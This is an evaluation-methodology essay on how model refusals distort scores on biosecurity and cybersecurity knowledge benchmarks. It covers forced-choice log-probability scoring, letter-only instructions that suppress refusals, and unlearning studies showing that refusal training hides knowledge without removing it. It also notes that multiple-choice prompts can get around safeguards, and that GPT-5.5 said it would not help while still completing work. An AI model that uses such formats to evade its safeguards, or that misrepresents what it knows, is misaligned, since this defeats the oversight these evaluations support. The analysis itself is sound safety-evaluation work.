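When two models refuse different questions, their refusal-excluded scores are based on different sets of questions. Suppose a test has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. The first model answers everything and gets 54 easy and 16 hard questions right, for a score of 70%. The second refuses all the hard questions and gets 51 of the easy ones right, for a refusal-excluded score of 85%. On the 60 questions that both answered, the first model did better, 90% to 85%, even though its overall score is 15 points lower.

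Comparing models only on the questions that all of them answered removes this distortion, but it can leave very few questions. If five models each refuse 30% of a 100-question test, and their refusals are unrelated, only about 17 questions will remain (0.7⁵ = 0.168). If they all refuse the same 30 questions, 70 will remain, but those will probably be the least hazardous, so the comparison will be fair but a poor measure of the knowledge that the test was built to assess.

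The shared set can be no larger than the set of questions answered by the model that refuses most. In *RefusalBench*, Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic gave 19 leading models identical biology research prompts in May 2026, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. These were research requests, not exam questions, but a comparison of all 19 models on shared prompts could have used at most about 5% of the prompts. Including Opus 4 would leave roughly ten questions or fewer on HPCT and no attempts on Screening Evasion.

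Evaluators can keep more questions by comparing models in pairs, using only the questions both models answered. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 would share about 65 questions on HPCT, enough for a useful comparison. But each pair would have its own set of questions, so the results might not combine into a single ranking. For example, model A could outscore model B, B could outscore C, and C could still outscore A.

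The method also needs a record of which questions each model refused and which it got right. Outsiders don't have this record for MBCT and HPCT, because SecureBio keeps both tests private and publishes only summary figures so that developers cannot tune their models to particular questions. This protection is sensible, but it means that only SecureBio, or someone it trusts with the records, could check whether Opus 4 still leads on shared questions.

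### Refusals that contain an answer

To leave refusals out, an evaluator has to decide which responses are refusals. SecureBio's GPT-5.5 assessment showed that this can be hard when a model can write at length. On the Screening Evasion task, GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused in 23% of attempts, but it usually still submitted a partly correct answer in those attempts. On some protein-design tasks, it said it would not help but kept using its tools and completed part or all of the work.

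SecureBio dropped every protein-design run that contained a statement of refusal. This rule is clear, but it discards direct evidence of ability. It left no runs to score on the planning task, although many of the plans that GPT-5.5 offered as safer alternatives met many of the original task's criteria. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at least 20 times on each protein-design task, compared with ten for other models, and still found it difficult to draw conclusions from the few runs without refusals.

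Counting refusals that include an answer letter as answers could greatly change the score of a model that refuses often. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions and gets 65 of the other 100 right, so its score with refusals excluded is 65%. Suppose 300 of its refusals also include an answer letter, and 240 of those letters are correct. If the evaluator treats these 300 responses as answers, the score rises to 305/400, or about 76%. Reclassifying only the 240 correct responses would be a mistake because it would leave the 60 incorrect ones out of the score.

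SecureBio found these mixtures of refusal and answer on long agent tasks, not on multiple-choice tests. A one-letter reply can't contain both, although a model that explains itself first could produce both. GPT-5.5 refused so few multiple-response questions that its results show almost nothing about how often models give such mixed replies.

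## Forcing a choice through answer-letter probabilities

In forced-choice scoring, the evaluator takes an answer to every question from the letter probabilities rather than from a written reply. There are therefore no refusals to identify, and the score always covers all N questions.

### From a question to a letter

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. Software usually works with the logarithms of these probabilities. For example, a probability of 0.20 has a log-probability of −1.61, and 0.12 has −2.12. A larger probability always has a larger logarithm, so probabilities and log-probabilities rank the tokens in the same order.

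The forced-choice procedure uses only the probabilities for the first token after the question:

1. The program sets out the subject, the question and the four lettered options as text that ends with "Answer:".
2. The model processes this text once.
3. The program reads the log-probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token.
4. It takes the letter with the highest value as the model's answer.
5. It compares that letter with the key and divides the number of matches by N.

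This is WMDP's original scoring method. Li and colleagues ran the benchmark in lm-evaluation-harness, a free testing framework from the research group EleutherAI, using its default format without worked examples. They took the letter with the "top logit" among the four as the model's answer. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The conversion keeps their order, so the letter with the top logit also has the top probability. The harness generally scores multiple-choice tasks this way. An error report from the user arulp18 shows that its multiple-choice setting requests log-likelihoods rather than written text.

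NVIDIA's *Log-Probability Evaluation* recommends this method for base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, and notes that the calculation gives the same result every time. The evaluator also doesn't need a program to find an answer letter in a paragraph of prose.

### What happens to a likely refusal

Suppose a model has read a question and assigns these probabilities to the next token. The token "I" would start a refusal such as "I can't help with that".

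| Next token | Probability | Share among the four letters |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.55 | – |
| B | 0.20 | 50% |
| C | 0.12 | 30% |
| A | 0.05 | 12.5% |
| D | 0.03 | 7.5% |
| All others | 0.05 | – |

If the model writes freely, it will most likely refuse. The program compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters, so the forced choice is B. Together the letters have a probability of 0.40, and B has half of that (0.20/0.40). If B is correct, the question earns a full point. With a written refusal, the same question would earn zero if refusals count as wrong, or be left out of the score if refusals are excluded.

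The example assumes that "I" signals a refusal, which is realistic for some models. Epifantsev and colleagues checked the first token of every reply Llama-3.1-8B gave when it was asked the WMDP questions without answer options. "I" opened 99.5% of the refusals and only 1.7% of the other replies, and about 87% of the replies that began with "I" were refusals. The sign was less reliable for Qwen3-8B, which opened its refusals with "I" or "As" ("As a language model..."). It refused so rarely that only about 60% of the replies with those openings were refusals.

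Evaluators can also take the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, as Epifantsev and colleagues did, counting anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal. In the example that token is "I", so their rule would record a refusal. It would also wrongly record one for a model that was about to write "The answer is B". The two rules are easy to confuse because both use the same probabilities from the same run, but comparing only the four letters can never register a refusal.

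An evaluator can record both results, along with the total probability of the four letters. A total of 0.40 means the model would probably not begin its answer with one of them. The forced-choice score doesn't reflect this, because B earns the same point whether the total is 0.99 or 0.01.

It is less clear how much the ranking of the letters reveals about knowledge when their total probability is very small. The forced choice estimates which letter the model would give if it had to give one. Epifantsev and colleagues found similar accuracy on refused and unrefused questions, which is encouraging, but they measured it with an instruction to reply with a single letter. That instruction makes refusals rare, so the model was hardly ever about to refuse when they read its answer. Their result doesn't show that the letters remain informative when "I" has most of the probability.

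### Telling refusal training from the removal of knowledge

The forced-choice score is especially useful in studies of unlearning, where researchers need to know whether a model has lost knowledge or only learned to refuse. Refusal training makes a refusal more probable and the letters less probable, but it need not change the letters' order. Suppose further training raises the probability of "I" in the example from 0.55 to 0.95 and shrinks all the others in proportion. B falls from 0.20 to about 0.022 and C from 0.12 to about 0.013. The model will now almost always refuse, but the forced choice is still B. If training removes the knowledge instead, the model should no longer favour the correct letter, and its score should fall towards 25%.

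Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, measured both the forced-choice score on WMDP biology and the share of questions that models refused when they had to answer in their own words. They applied several treatments to Zephyr-7B and to a second model with about 8 billion parameters, which the paper calls Llama-3-8B in one place and Qwen3-8B in another. One treatment was refusal training, which paired questions about biological weapons with replies that declined to answer. Another was NPO, an unlearning method that makes the model less likely to produce the text it is meant to forget. RMU, the method from the WMDP paper, scrambles the model's internal activity on such text. After RMU, Gu and colleagues applied their own method, ReVa, which steers that activity towards a pattern associated with declining.

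| Model | Treatment | Forced-choice score | Open-ended refusal rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model | None | 71.1% | 5.9% | 63.8% |
| 8B model | Refusal training | 70.7% | 15.0% | 63.6% |
| 8B model | NPO | 27.7% | 0.2% | 50.6% |
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.7% | 1.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU, then ReVa | 30.6% | 60.9% | 57.6% |

Refusal training raised the refusal rate by nine percentage points and lowered the score by 0.4 points, or about five questions out of 1,273. NPO brought the score close to chance, and the model almost stopped refusing.

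This is a weak test of refusal training, because the trained model still attempted 85% of the questions. Gu and colleagues report a higher refusal rate for the same kind of training on Zephyr-7B, again with high accuracy. Their refusal rates include replies such as "I don't know" as well as safety refusals.

The refusal-trained 8B model still had the knowledge, as its forced-choice score had indicated. When Gu and colleagues asked the models that had declined whether they were really sure they didn't know the answer, this model stood by only 35% of its refusals, compared with 94% for the original. It therefore declined and then held firm on a slightly smaller share of all questions after the training (5.3%) than before it (5.6%).

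Some unlearning researchers treat refusal as a success. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) counts replies that give no information as the expected result of unlearning, and reports a 92.72% rate of such replies for its best method on open-ended questions. Refusal is a reasonable aim for what users see, but it is not evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### Why a low score may not mean that knowledge is gone

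A model can also score near 25% because the treatment has damaged it. After NPO, the 8B model in Gu and colleagues' study answered 519 questions correctly on a test of general world knowledge, down from 1,720. To see how it was choosing its answers, they added a fifth option to the WMDP questions. The treated model chose this option 71% of the time, both when it read "I don't know" and when it was an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, so it was favouring a position regardless of what the option said. The original model chose "I don't know" 12% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 2% of the time.

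*Leak@k* (2025) ran a similar experiment without this control. When given a fifth option that declined to answer, the original model chose it for 12.4% of WMDP biology questions, a model treated with RMU for 62.5%, and one treated with NPO for 94.2%. *Leak@k* takes these results as evidence that NPO effectively removes the knowledge. A preference for the letter E would not explain the figures, because *Leak@k* compared the probabilities of the options' wording, not of their letters. But without an irrelevant option for comparison, one can't tell whether the NPO model chose the fifth option for its meaning.

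Li and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of biology and cybersecurity but not of chemistry, so the WMDP chemistry score serves as a control. RMU roughly halved Zephyr-7B's biology score but left its chemistry score at 45.8%. SSD, an older unlearning method, lowered the chemistry score to 33.8% and the MMLU score from 58.1% to 40.7%, which suggests general damage. A low score in a target subject is better evidence of selective unlearning when scores in other subjects do not fall. RMU also cut Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's ordinary virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, so it was not perfectly selective.

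A score near chance means that the model does not currently favour the correct letter, but someone who can retrain the model may be able to recover the knowledge. Li and colleagues applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr-7B, and then trained it further on the cybersecurity texts they had used for unlearning. Its WMDP cybersecurity score recovered. The model may have relearned some of the knowledge from the texts, but Li and colleagues suggest that RMU, which changes only three layers of the model, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

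A score can also stay above chance after unlearning has worked on the material it targeted. *SHRED* (2026) searched the texts that researchers use for unlearning for long keywords from each correct WMDP answer. It found at least one keyword for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Many matches were coincidences, so the true overlap is probably smaller, although the search would also miss answers that consist of a number or a short command. The remaining score may therefore reflect a poor choice of texts rather than a weak unlearning method, but it still matters for assessing hazards because the model has that knowledge.

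### When the first token and the written answer disagree

The forced choice is meant to provide an answer when the model's written reply is a refusal. It can also differ from the written reply when the model does answer, and then the score may mismeasure the model's knowledge.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable first letter with the written answer in six open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They used 414 survey questions about public issues, shuffled the options ten times, and trained a classifier to identify the option in each written reply. The two differed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B. The rate fell with model size, to 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals were a major cause, since Llama 2 7B declined up to 51.4% of the questions, but a considerable share of the differences were unrelated to safety.

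They found the same problem on MMLU, where answers are either right or wrong, so the effect on accuracy is visible. The table also includes a result for Gemma 7B from *Look at the Text*, a follow-up by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024).

| Model | Disagreement on MMLU | Accuracy from written answers | Accuracy from first-token letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
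| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |

In every row, the letter probabilities gave the lower score. For Gemma 7B the gap was more than 20 points, and its forced-choice score was close to chance even though it could answer half the questions in writing. This is a serious problem for hazard tests, because an evaluator might use the forced choice to avoid underestimating a model that refuses, but the forced-choice score can also underestimate what a model knows.

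Refusals can lower a model's score on written answers relative to its score from letter probabilities. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so it failed that subject completely on written answers, while its letter probabilities still produced a score. Its overall accuracy was nevertheless higher on written answers, because letter-probability scoring lost more from disagreements between the two methods on other questions than it gained from avoiding refusals.

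Part of the problem is that the program may look for the letter in the wrong place. Wang, Hu and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 models began every reply with a space token and that Gemma 7B usually wrote "Answer:" before its letter. A program that reads the first token is then comparing the probabilities of four letters at a position where these models usually put something else. Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the choices slightly more stable, though still less stable than the written answers.

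These figures describe models from 2023 and early 2024, and newer models may follow a format much better. Epifantsev and colleagues found that when the prompt demanded only a letter, the most probable first token for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B was almost always one of the four answer letters. When the top token is a letter and the model always writes its most probable token, the forced choice and the written letter must agree. An evaluator can check any model by counting how often its most probable first token, out of the whole vocabulary, is an answer letter. If it rarely is, the evaluator needs to compare the forced-choice score with written answers before relying on it.

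### Option order and prompt wording

Letter probabilities also depend on details unrelated to knowledge, such as the order of the options. Wang, Hu and colleagues asked the models each question several times, reordering the options, and calculated the entropy of the answers, a measure of how much they varied. Entropy is 0 if the model always chooses the same option and 1 if it splits its choices evenly between two. For Llama 2 7B, it was 1.04 when the answer was taken from the first-token probabilities and 0.68 when it was taken from the written response. For Mistral 7B, whose first token and written answer rarely disagreed, it was 0.52 with both methods.

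A worked example in the prompt can greatly shift the answer-letter probabilities. When Wang, Ma and colleagues showed Llama 2 70B a dummy question that ended in "Answer: C", the model's first-token choice on the real survey questions was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt simply told it to begin with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly among the options. The standard WMDP format avoids this problem because it contains no worked examples.

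Evaluators can reduce the effect of option order by asking each question in several orders and averaging the results. They can also apply a statistical correction such as PriDe, which estimates a model's general preference for each letter and removes it from the probabilities. In tests by Wang, Hu and colleagues, PriDe usually helped, but the written answers of Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B were still more accurate than their corrected first-token choices.

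Li and colleagues used the harness because comparisons between models are more reliable when everyone uses the same prompt. However, a shared prompt does not make the test equally fair to every model, since one may begin its answer with the letter and another with a phrase.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The forced-choice procedure skips this step and reads the letter probabilities straight after the question, so the score reflects what the model can do in a single step. Epifantsev and colleagues switched off Qwen3-8B's reasoning for their tests, giving the model an empty reasoning section instead.

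Having no room to reason before answering may matter little for questions that ask for a fact, but it probably matters more for WMDP's cybersecurity questions, about 880 of which ask the model to analyse program code or captured network traffic. A person would work through such a question on paper, and a reasoning model would write out similar steps before answering. The forced-choice score could therefore understate the ability of reasoning models, which worry evaluators most.

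An evaluator could let the model reason first and read the letter probabilities afterwards. This would test more of the model's ability, but it would also bring back refusals. The model might decide while reasoning not to answer, and the letter probabilities would then be conditioned on that refusal.

### Which models and tests allow it

The method needs the model's probabilities, which providers of commercial models often don't make available. lm-evaluation-harness' *API Model Backend* explains that multiple-choice tasks work only through completion interfaces, which continue a given text, and not through chat interfaces, which reply to a message. arulp18's test of a chat model stopped with an error for this reason. According to NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities*, the interface must also be able to return log-probabilities together with the text that the harness sent, so that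 the harness can look up each letter's probability.

An interface that returns only the most probable tokens may omit the answer letters. If a provider returned the top five, the list in the example above would include "I", B and C, which is enough to identify B as the most probable letter. After heavy refusal training, however, all five tokens could be ways of opening a refusal. The evaluator would then see no letters, and the method would fail on the questions the model is most likely to refuse, where it is most needed.

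Li and colleagues faced the access problem with GPT-4, the only model in their comparison that they couldn't download. They write that they "manually evaluated" it with the same prompt template, but they don't explain how they read its answers or handled any refusals. The original WMDP results may therefore combine two scoring methods in one table. GPT-4 scored 82.2% on biology, 55.3% on cybersecurity and 64.7% on chemistry, the highest results in the paper. If it refused some questions and they counted those as wrong, these figures understate its knowledge.

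The standard four-letter method doesn't work on multiple-response tests such as VCT and HPCT, because no single token contains an answer made up of several statements. An evaluator would have to compare the probabilities of whole sequences of letters. The evaluator could instead ask about each statement separately and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false", but that would be a different test, and its scores would not be directly comparable with the published ones. Even an evaluator with full access to Claude Opus 4 therefore couldn't use the standard method to score its refusals on HPCT.

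## Why models rarely refuse when told to reply with a letter

The number of refusals depends partly on how the evaluator words the prompt. Many multiple-choice prompts contain a letter instruction, a sentence that tells the model to reply with a single answer letter and nothing else. If the model complies, there is no refusal to count as wrong or leave out of the score. Reading answers from letter probabilities overrides a refusal after the model has processed the question, whereas a letter instruction acts earlier and has the model write the letter itself.

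Inspect's WMDP prompt allows only an answer line, but a template in lm-evaluation-harness's *prompt formats* has the model end its response with "The best answer is" and a letter, so it can write something else first.

### WMDP with and without answer options

Epifantsev and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on hazard tests. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the WMDP questions with and without answer options. For the multiple-choice format, they used a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the question) to tell the model to output only the letter of the correct answer and "Nothing else". For the open-ended format, they told the model to answer as accurately as possible and reworded 830 questions that had referred to the options. For example, they changed "Which of the following genes" to "What genes".

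They asked Llama each open-ended question ten times and Qwen eight times, and searched the replies for refusal phrases such as "I cannot".

| Model | Open-ended replies | Open-ended refusals | Open-ended refusal rate | Multiple-choice refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36,680 | 3,713 | 10.1% | Almost none |
| Qwen3-8B | 29,344 | 375 | 1.3% | Almost none |

Epifantsev and colleagues measured refusals differently in the two formats. In the multiple-choice format, they checked only whether the most probable first token was an answer letter. If a model would refuse a question three times in ten, this check will probably miss it, because a refusal is not the model's most likely reply. But this can't explain the whole difference in refusal rates. Llama refused some questions in at least six of ten open-ended attempts, yet almost never refused those same questions in the multiple-choice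 format.

A lack of knowledge does not explain Llama's refusals, since it was about as accurate on the questions it usually refused as on the rest. When told to reply with a letter, it answers those questions too, so for these two models the multiple-choice score is a fairly complete measure of how well they can pick the right option.

### Which part of the prompt prevents refusals

The two formats differ in several ways, any of which could have reduced refusals. To separate the effects of these differences, Epifantsev and colleagues took 154 questions that Llama had mostly refused in the open-ended format but answered correctly in the multiple-choice format. They tried several prompts that all showed the four options and ended with "Answer:". For each, they measured the probability that the reply would begin with "I", the usual first word of Llama's refusals.

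| Prompt | Probability of a refusal opening |
|---|---|
| Question and options only | About 0.5 |
| With a sentence describing the task as multiple choice | About 0.34 to 0.52 |
| With that sentence and a letter instruction | About 0.05 |

Telling Llama to reply with a letter raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. The result was much the same for three different wordings, and whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message. Describing the task as multiple choice had little effect. Showing the options also seems to have had little effect, since Llama was still about as likely as not to start with "I" when it could see them.

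The figure of 0.75 is inflated because the 154 questions were ones Llama was known to get right. But the fall in refusals doesn't depend on that selection, since Epifantsev and colleagues found the same pattern on questions that Llama had mostly refused and then answered incorrectly. Qwen3-8B also settled on a letter only when the prompt required one, although this test used just 40 questions.

All three wordings required the model to reply with only a letter. Epifantsev and colleagues did not test looser wordings, like the one in lm-evaluation-harness, which let a model refuse before it gives a letter.

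These results suggest that the same model could refuse at very different rates on two standard versions of WMDP. The original prompt has no letter instruction, so a chat model given it may well be about to refuse, although Li and colleagues' scoring method would not reveal this. Inspect's prompt tells the model to reply with a letter, so a model given that prompt may have little tendency to refuse.

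### Evidence from inside the models

Epifantsev and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the models' internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a technique called the tuned lens estimates which token the model would predict after each one. With the letter instruction, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply in the middle layers, between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The probability of starting a refusal stayed near zero throughout, even on questions that the model usually refused in the open-ended format. Without the options and the letter instruction, the probability of starting a refusal rose gradually, from around layer 11 in Llama and layer 16 in Qwen.

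A low probability of refusal at the last layer is expected, since the model ends up writing a letter. The earlier layers are more informative because they suggest that refusal never started to become likely, rather than becoming likely at first and then less likely than the letter.

Epifantsev and colleagues also measured how closely Llama's internal activity matched the "refusal direction", a pattern that earlier research had linked to refusing. On their scale, 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. For questions that Llama mostly refused in the open-ended format, the match was about 0.11 to 0.12 in that format but only 0.035 to 0.038 in the multiple-choice format. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03, and a reference set of harmful prompts scored about 0.34. By this measure, Llama processed a hazardous question with an instruction to reply with a letter much like a harmless one.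 The results for Qwen were weak because both formats gave values near zero and only 67 questions were in the refused group.

Refusal activity is weaker when the model chooses a letter, but these measurements do not show that choosing a letter causes the difference. To test this, Epifantsev and colleagues switched off the ten attention heads (small components of the network) that contributed most to the answer letters in Llama. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a refusal opening rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed little.

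This supports the idea that selecting a letter competes with refusing, but the effect is small. Even with the heads switched off, Llama was far more likely to give the correct letter than to refuse. Refusals did not return in Qwen, or when a system prompt demanded a letter. The evidence for the causal explanation therefore comes from one model under some conditions. The drop in refusals is much better established, because it appeared in both models and doesn't depend on any explanation of its cause.

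### Choosing a letter when every option is wrong

Models also follow letter instructions when every option is wrong. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple addition problems with two wrong options and told them to "Respond solely with A or B". One problem was 0 + 0, with the options 1 and 4. A model passed if it said neither option was right or gave the correct sum. For comparison, the same models answered questions with one right and one wrong option.

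| Model | Accuracy with one right option | Passed, both options wrong | Passed, after a warning that the answer might be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 94.5% | 42.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base model | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, after training on human preferences | 89.1% | 16% | 53% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do the sums but almost always chose a wrong option when there was no right one. A one-sentence warning changed Claude's behaviour almost completely, so the first result came from following the prompt, not from failing to notice the error. Llama 3.1-405B passed 42.5% of the time with the original instruction but 80.2% on average with six similar ones, and the four models that Góral and colleagues tested without any such instruction generally did better.

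The two versions of Qwen2-Math-7B suggest that training a model to be helpful makes it more likely to pick a letter regardless, but the evidence from other models is mixed. DeepSeekMath-7B passed 92% of the time as a base model, 12% after instruction training and 100% after further training on human preferences.

A smaller experiment by Góral and colleagues comes closer to testing refusals on safety grounds, as distinct from pointing out a wrong option. It used 50 questions whose options were all unsafe or plainly wrong, such as bad advice on using household bleach. With the usual letter instruction, GPT-4o declined to choose in 88% of cases and Llama 3.1-405B in 96%. As before, stronger wording reduced refusals, but only to 68% and 82% when the prompt also said that the models had to choose one of the options. WMDP questions, by contrast, have one correct option, so a model can comply without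 saying anything false.

These models date from 2024. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) ran a similar test on newer models that choose from lists, and added a "none of the above" option. The models selected it for 93% to 100% of lists filled with random wrong choices. When the wrong choices were more plausible, the models selected it for 79% to 88% of lists in one dataset and only 7% to 37% in another. Models can therefore decline within the format, though not reliably, if it includes an option for doing so, which WMDP questions do not.

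### Models that refuse anyway

Not every model stops refusing when told to reply with a letter. In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues asked six models survey questions with increasingly strict instructions, from "select ONE of the listed options" to a demand that the answer start with a single letter. Five of the six refused most often under the loosest instruction. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject even though the prompt told it to "only give a single letter".

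*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reports even larger differences among ten models that were asked whether they agreed with 62 political statements. Without an instruction to choose, even the most compliant model failed to pick an option for about a quarter of the statements, and several never picked one. Instructions such as "Only answer with the label" got at least 80.6% valid answers from two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but few or none from two versions of its GPT-4. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion and only six refused outright, so most were not refusals on safety grounds.

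Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave four models medical exam questions and told them to end their replies with "ANSWER:" and a letter. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, refused 17.4% of the 1,273 questions in MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, and 12.4% of the 2,450 text questions in MedXpertQA, a harder set for specialists. The other three models refused at most 0.4% of either test.

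Most of these refusals look like filter blocks. Of the 305 refused MedXpertQA replies, 266 were empty, which suggests that a filter stopped the exchange before the model wrote anything. The other 39 contained clinical reasoning that was also blocked. An instruction to reply with a letter changes what the model writes, so it has no obvious way to prevent a block that depends on the question's subject.

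Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 also refused many questions on HPCT, even though the test lists answer options. HPCT is a multiple-response test, and the models may have reasoned before answering. Epifantsev and colleagues tested two small models on a single benchmark, with reasoning switched off. Their finding shows that a prompt can easily suppress refusals, but a letter instruction may not suppress them in the leading models, so evaluators need to count refusals even when the prompt forbids them.

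### Multiple-choice and open-ended scores on other tests

Removing the answer options changes more than the refusal rate. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked five models the same 220 questions with and without options. The questions came from three safety benchmarks and two knowledge tests.

| Test | What a higher score means | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
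|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Less tendency to tell users what they want to hear | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions repeated | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | Less social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI factual recall | More knowledge about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | More academic knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The models looked safer without answer options on all three safety benchmarks, by about 5 to 20 points. *Fake Alignment* (2023) found that older models also did worse on multiple-choice questions about subjects such as privacy and legality than on open-ended versions. Researchers have also found that multiple-choice prompts built to get around safeguards reduce refusals. The pattern is less clear for questions about values. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites studies with conflicting findings on which way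 forced choices shift a model's answers.

The difference varied widely between models. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 32.9 points higher without answer options, while GPT-5.2 scored only 2.9 points higher, so a correction calculated for one model would be badly wrong for another.

Gringras used a program to read the multiple-choice answers and another language model to judge the open-ended ones, so part of each difference may come from the scoring method. The knowledge test on AI had only ten questions, too few to show that format makes no difference there. None of the five tests measures hazardous knowledge, and Gringras leaves open whether the effect would be similar for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects.

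The MMLU result matters most for hazard tests because it shows that a model can lose points without refusing. Recalling an answer is usually harder than recognising it in a list. If an evaluator removes the options from WMDP and the score falls, the cause may be refusals, harder questions or both, so the evaluator has to count refusals separately.

Some questions also stop making sense without their options. In the MMLU sample, three of the 50 questions still referred to options that had been removed. Leaving them out reduced the gap for questions put directly to the models from 8.8 to 6.0 points. WMDP has the same problem. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained without hazardous texts, used OpenAI's o3 to identify which WMDP biology questions could be asked only as multiple choice. Epifantsev and colleagues reworded such questions and kept the full set, so a few of their open-ended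 "refusals" could be complaints that information was missing.

Their search for set phrases also adds some uncertainty. Gringras found that replacing a language-model judge with a keyword-based refusal detector would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Those findings involved longer replies from more complicated systems, where keywords are probably less reliable. Errors in the phrase search could shift Llama's 10.1% somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain the drop from about 0.5 to 0.05 in the probability of a refusal opening, because that measurement used the phrase search only to choose the questions.

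### Interpreting a near-zero refusal rate

The model in the earlier example refuses 200 of 1,000 questions and scores 60% if refusals count as wrong, or 75% if they are left out. If the evaluator adds an instruction to reply with a letter, and the model then answers every question with the same 75% accuracy, both scores are 75%. The instruction has raised the score that counts refusals as wrong by 15 points, even though the model is unchanged.

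Rare refusals make the test a better measure of what a model knows, but they can mislead an evaluator about what users will get, because users rarely supply four options and ask for a letter. An evaluator who relied on the multiple-choice run would have reported that Llama-3.1-8B refuses almost none of the WMDP questions, when it refused about one in ten open-ended requests for the same information. This would have made the model's safeguards look weaker than they are. A letter also gives a user less than an open-ended answer would, since it only identifies which listed option is correct.

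Epifantsev and colleagues recommend running open-ended questions alongside multiple-choice ones so that readers can see the difference. Even their 10.1% refusal rate on open-ended questions does not estimate refusals in ordinary use, because the prompt told the model to answer as accurately as possible and WMDP leaves out the most sensitive questions. Real requests also come with context, such as a stated purpose or a longer task. A test that strictly requires a letter could hide almost all of the wide differences between models that Brkic and colleagues found on biology research prompts.

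## Reporting the refusal rate as a separate number

An evaluator who publishes the refusal rate doesn't have to choose between counting refusals as wrong and leaving them out. The count-as-wrong score equals (1 − r)a, so a reader who knows r and either score can work out the other:

a = (C/N)/(1 − r)

If a model refuses 20% of the questions and scores 60% when refusals count as wrong, its score with refusals excluded is 0.60/0.80, or 75%. When the refusal rate is reported, it therefore matters little which score the evaluator publishes, as long as the evaluator says which one it is.

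Rounding can make this calculation imprecise when a model refuses nearly every question. If an evaluator publishes a refusal rate of 95% and a count-as-wrong score of 3%, both rounded to whole percentages, the refusal-excluded score could be anything from about 45% to 78%. Publishing the counts N, C and R avoids the problem.

If the evaluator runs the test several times, the refusal rate also doesn't show how the refusals are spread across questions. A rate of 20% could mean that the model refused the same 200 of 1,000 questions in every run, so the evaluator has no answers to those 200. It could also mean that the model refused each question in one run out of five, so the evaluator has answers to all 1,000.

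### Accuracy, precision and coverage in LAB-Bench

LAB-Bench, a set of tests of practical biology research skills by Laurent and colleagues (2024), uses a similar scheme. Its multiple-choice questions include an option for declining because there is not enough information to answer. Laurent and colleagues report three numbers:

- **Accuracy** is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.
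- **Coverage** is the share of questions on which the model chose an actual answer.
- **Precision** is the share of those answers that were correct.

Accuracy equals coverage times precision, just as the count-as-wrong score equals (1 − r) times a, but low coverage means something different in the two cases. A model that chooses the "insufficient information" option probably doesn't know the answer, so high precision with low coverage describes a cautious research assistant. A safety refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the answer, so a model with low coverage on a hazard test could still know a great deal.

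The LAB-Bench option is also easier to count because it has its own letter. A safety refusal falls outside the listed options, so the evaluator has to find it in the text of the reply. Adding a similar option to WMDP would not solve this, because a model might choose it to avoid a dangerous question or for no good reason. One unlearned model chose an added fifth option 71% of the time, regardless of the option's wording.

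### Refusals in Meta's Code World Model report

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) helps readers by listing refusal rates on 13 tests for Code World Model, Meta's open model for programming, and three other open models. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder refused nothing, and Code World Model refused only 0.12% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused some questions on five of the tests.

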